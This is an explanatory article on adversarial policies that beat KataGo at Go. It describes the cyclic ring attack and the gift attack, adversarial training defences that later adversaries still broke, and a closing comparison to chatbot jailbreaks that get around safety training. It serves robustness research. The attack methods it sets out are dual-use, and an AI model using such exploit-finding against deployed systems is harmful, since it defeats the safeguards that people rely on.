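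### How the cyclic attack works

The second adversary uses what the researchers call the cyclic attack:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly builds a second wall around the outside of the ring.
4. The ring is now trapped between the stones inside it and the wall outside. Unless KataGo breaks out or captures some of the stones around it, the adversary fills the ring's last liberties and removes it from the board.

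The ring is usually so large that losing it decides the game. A Go expert on the team analysed one typical win. The adversary opened with poor moves, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary set up the inner group on move 20 and began to encircle the ring around move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might have found. In most of the games it lost to the adversary, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it.

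Wu has proposed an explanation in the online discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, such a network could pass running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree. In a ring, the totals can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so the group appears much safer than it is. To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu thinks large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so self-play gave the network little training in doing this.

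Wu was only a little over 70% confident in this account, but there is good evidence that the closed ring causes the error. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone so that the ring was no longer closed. This barely affected the position for a human player, but many KataGo snapshots then evaluated it very differently.

### Strong against KataGo, weak against everyone else

The cyclic adversary's win rate against the original KataGo fell as KataGo searched more, but it remained the favourite at every level that the researchers tested:

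| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, this puts KataGo's exploitability at 0.47 or more, close to the maximum of 0.5. The last two rows rest on small samples, and the true win rate at 10 million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Searching that much takes KataGo more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The researchers also had KataGo search with a billion visits in each of five positions where it had one last chance to win, and it chose a losing move every time.

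The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. KataGo bots had played there without search and with a slightly weaker network, and ranked between 31st and 35th among all players on the server. The adversary was therefore far weaker than KataGo against the same pool of players, even though it beat KataGo every time when KataGo played without search.

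GNU Go, an older program, ranks six or seven levels above the adversary on KGS. Published results put a copy of AlphaZero about 2,100 Elo points above GNU Go, and KataGo with 4,096 visits is probably stronger than that copy. Based on Elo ratings, the adversary should win fewer than one game in 100,000 against KataGo at that level of search, but it won 973 out of 1,000.

One flaw in this test is that the adversary chose its moves against humans as if it were facing KataGo. It might have done better with an accurate model of its opponents, though probably not by much. Its attack worked poorly against some early KataGo snapshots, which suggests it had learned the weaknesses of particular networks and little general skill.

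The adversary also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. These win rates are low, but a novice should never win such games. In the same online discussion, one of the researchers pointed out that a player who beat the world's top-ranked human 3.5% of the time would be rated in the world's top 250.

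### A human learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS, a version of KataGo that had no connection to the team. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. He then beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

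These wins show that the attack is a general plan rather than a memorised sequence of moves. Pelrine, a strong amateur, was a much better player than the adversary but far weaker than the programs he beat. Like the Arena's ten-win team, he steered the game into situations that his opponent handled badly. But he learned his method from a program that had played about a million training games, while the Arena team apparently worked out its own in less than four days.

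Some readers thought this difference mattered. One commenter objected that the exploit had taken 7–14% of the computation used to train KataGo. He compared it to querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a flaw in his play, and doubted that you would then be the one beating Carlsen. This is a fair objection to calling the result a victory of human skill, but it does not make KataGo any more robust, because the heavy computation has to be done only once. Pelrine beat Leela Zero without access to its network, using a plan that someone else had found against KataGo.

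### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded as soon as the attack became public, and from December 2022 they started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the latest network when that network used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network using 4,096 visits. It still used a cyclic attack, in a slightly different form.

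Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the one KataGo's developers were already using, with more positions and more training. The second started from the unprotected KataGo and ran for nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. If Wu was right about how information travels between neighbouring points, this might have removed the problem.

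The first two defences worked well against the original adversary. The network from December 2023 never lost to it, and by the end of the arms race KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to any adversary from earlier rounds. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, although neither had trained against the other. None of the defences held up against new adversaries trained to beat them:

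| Defence | New adversary's method | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
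| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one of these that does not use a ring. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' blog post, explains that KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and expects to capture one back. It can't recapture, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. The adversary uses the extra turn to bring a large dead group back to life. In the online discussion of the post, Wu writes that the network's predictions in these positions don't change with the repetition rule. He suspects this is because the rule almost never matters in ordinary games.

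Scientific American's report on the study, *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, gives the 91% and 81% figures without saying how much KataGo searched, which makes the defences look worse than they were. The gift attack became less effective with more search, and the adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network also fell, from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. The defences therefore made attacks harder to find and less reliable.

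Still, 512 visits is enough for superhuman play. The gift adversary used about 6% as much computation as the KataGo network it beat, and the separately trained adversary used less than 5%. Gleave told Scientific American that the new adversaries were still weak players and that his team had beaten them fairly easily. The original adversary was rated 17 kyu, but Tseng and colleagues do not report ratings for the new ones, so the evidence that they are weak overall is less precise.

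In the arms race, each new version of KataGo still beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, so it was not forgetting what it had learned. It failed to apply those lessons to slightly different rings, although a human player would find them all about equally easy to handle. Before the study, one participant in the earlier online discussion had predicted a cycle in which KataGo would learn to avoid rings in one corner, lose to rings in another, and forget the first lesson while learning the second.

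The vision transformer's failure makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the main cause. Wu's other point, that self-play rarely produces large rings, fits the new results better. In his comment on the second study, he lists many ways fights over rings can differ, such as the size of the ring, whether the group inside can survive, and how many liberties each side has. Once an adversary has found a flaw that works, its training doesn't reward it for finding others, so training against it corrects only a small part of the problem.

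### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Researchers appear to have published no comparable test of a KataGo network newer than the May 2024 one. The program is still in development, and KataGo's *Releases* (2026) lists a version from May 25, 2026, that mainly fixes bugs. The adversary's 56% win rate against the 2024 network is therefore the latest good measurement, but it may not apply to current networks.

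KataGo's current networks may well be harder to beat. Its developers added positions from the newer attacks to its training in February 2024, only three months before the release of the network that lost 56% of its games. If they have continued, the current networks have trained much more against these attacks. Wang and colleagues thought that enough such training might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too many resources. However, adding positions from known attacks did not stop the next adversary in 2023 or 2024, and Wu's list suggests that many kinds of ring remained unexplored. More likely than not, a newly trained adversary could still beat KataGo at moderate levels of search, though nobody has shown this.

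### Would a league have found the rings?

KataGo's original training had no counterpart to AlphaStar's league exploiters. Both sides in its self-play games used the same network, so neither would deliberately steer toward a position that the other misjudged. Both Go studies suggest that training with a varied population, as in AlphaStar's league, might produce a more robust agent than plain self-play, but neither tested this.

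The nine-round arms race came closest to a full league, since it resembles a main agent with a single main exploiter. But each adversary in the main sequence continued from the previous one instead of being reset like AlphaStar's main exploiters, and all the adversaries in that sequence kept using cyclic attacks. The failure of the arms race is therefore only weak evidence that a full league would also have failed.

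It is also unclear whether AlphaStar would have withstood an attack like the one that beat KataGo. The cyclic adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo. Similarly, an AlphaStar main exploiter could train for about 2% as many steps as a main agent completed over the whole run. But Wang and colleagues attacked a finished system that could not adapt to the adversary, and DeepMind did not report training a new exploiter against the final AlphaStar.

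### Superhuman on average

Wang and colleagues conclude that making a system more capable does not automatically make it robust. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far better than any human, it had trained in a game where every opponent tries to win, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years without, as far as the researchers know, finding this weakness. The result also conflicts with the spinning-top hypothesis, which implies that upsets should be rare at KataGo's level of skill.

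A common reply is that the fault lies with self-play rather than with strong systems in general. Wang and colleagues note that some specialists consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play can produce exploitable policies. On this view, KataGo's failure is a striking example of a known possibility, and weaker evidence about systems trained in other ways. Wang and colleagues partly agree. They write that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and name methods from poker and the board game Stratego that might do better.

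Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases, and Gleave now prefers to call them "typically superhuman." Gleave also argues that if researchers cannot fix such flaws in a game as simple as Go, they have little chance of soon fixing similar ones in chatbots, such as vulnerability to prompts that get around safety training. The comparison is reasonable as a warning, because Go gives defenders clear rules and an attacker who can only place stones or pass. But the tests covered just three defences, and in all of them KataGo was not updated while the adversary trained. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a system that kept updating during an attack might do better, but they did not test one.
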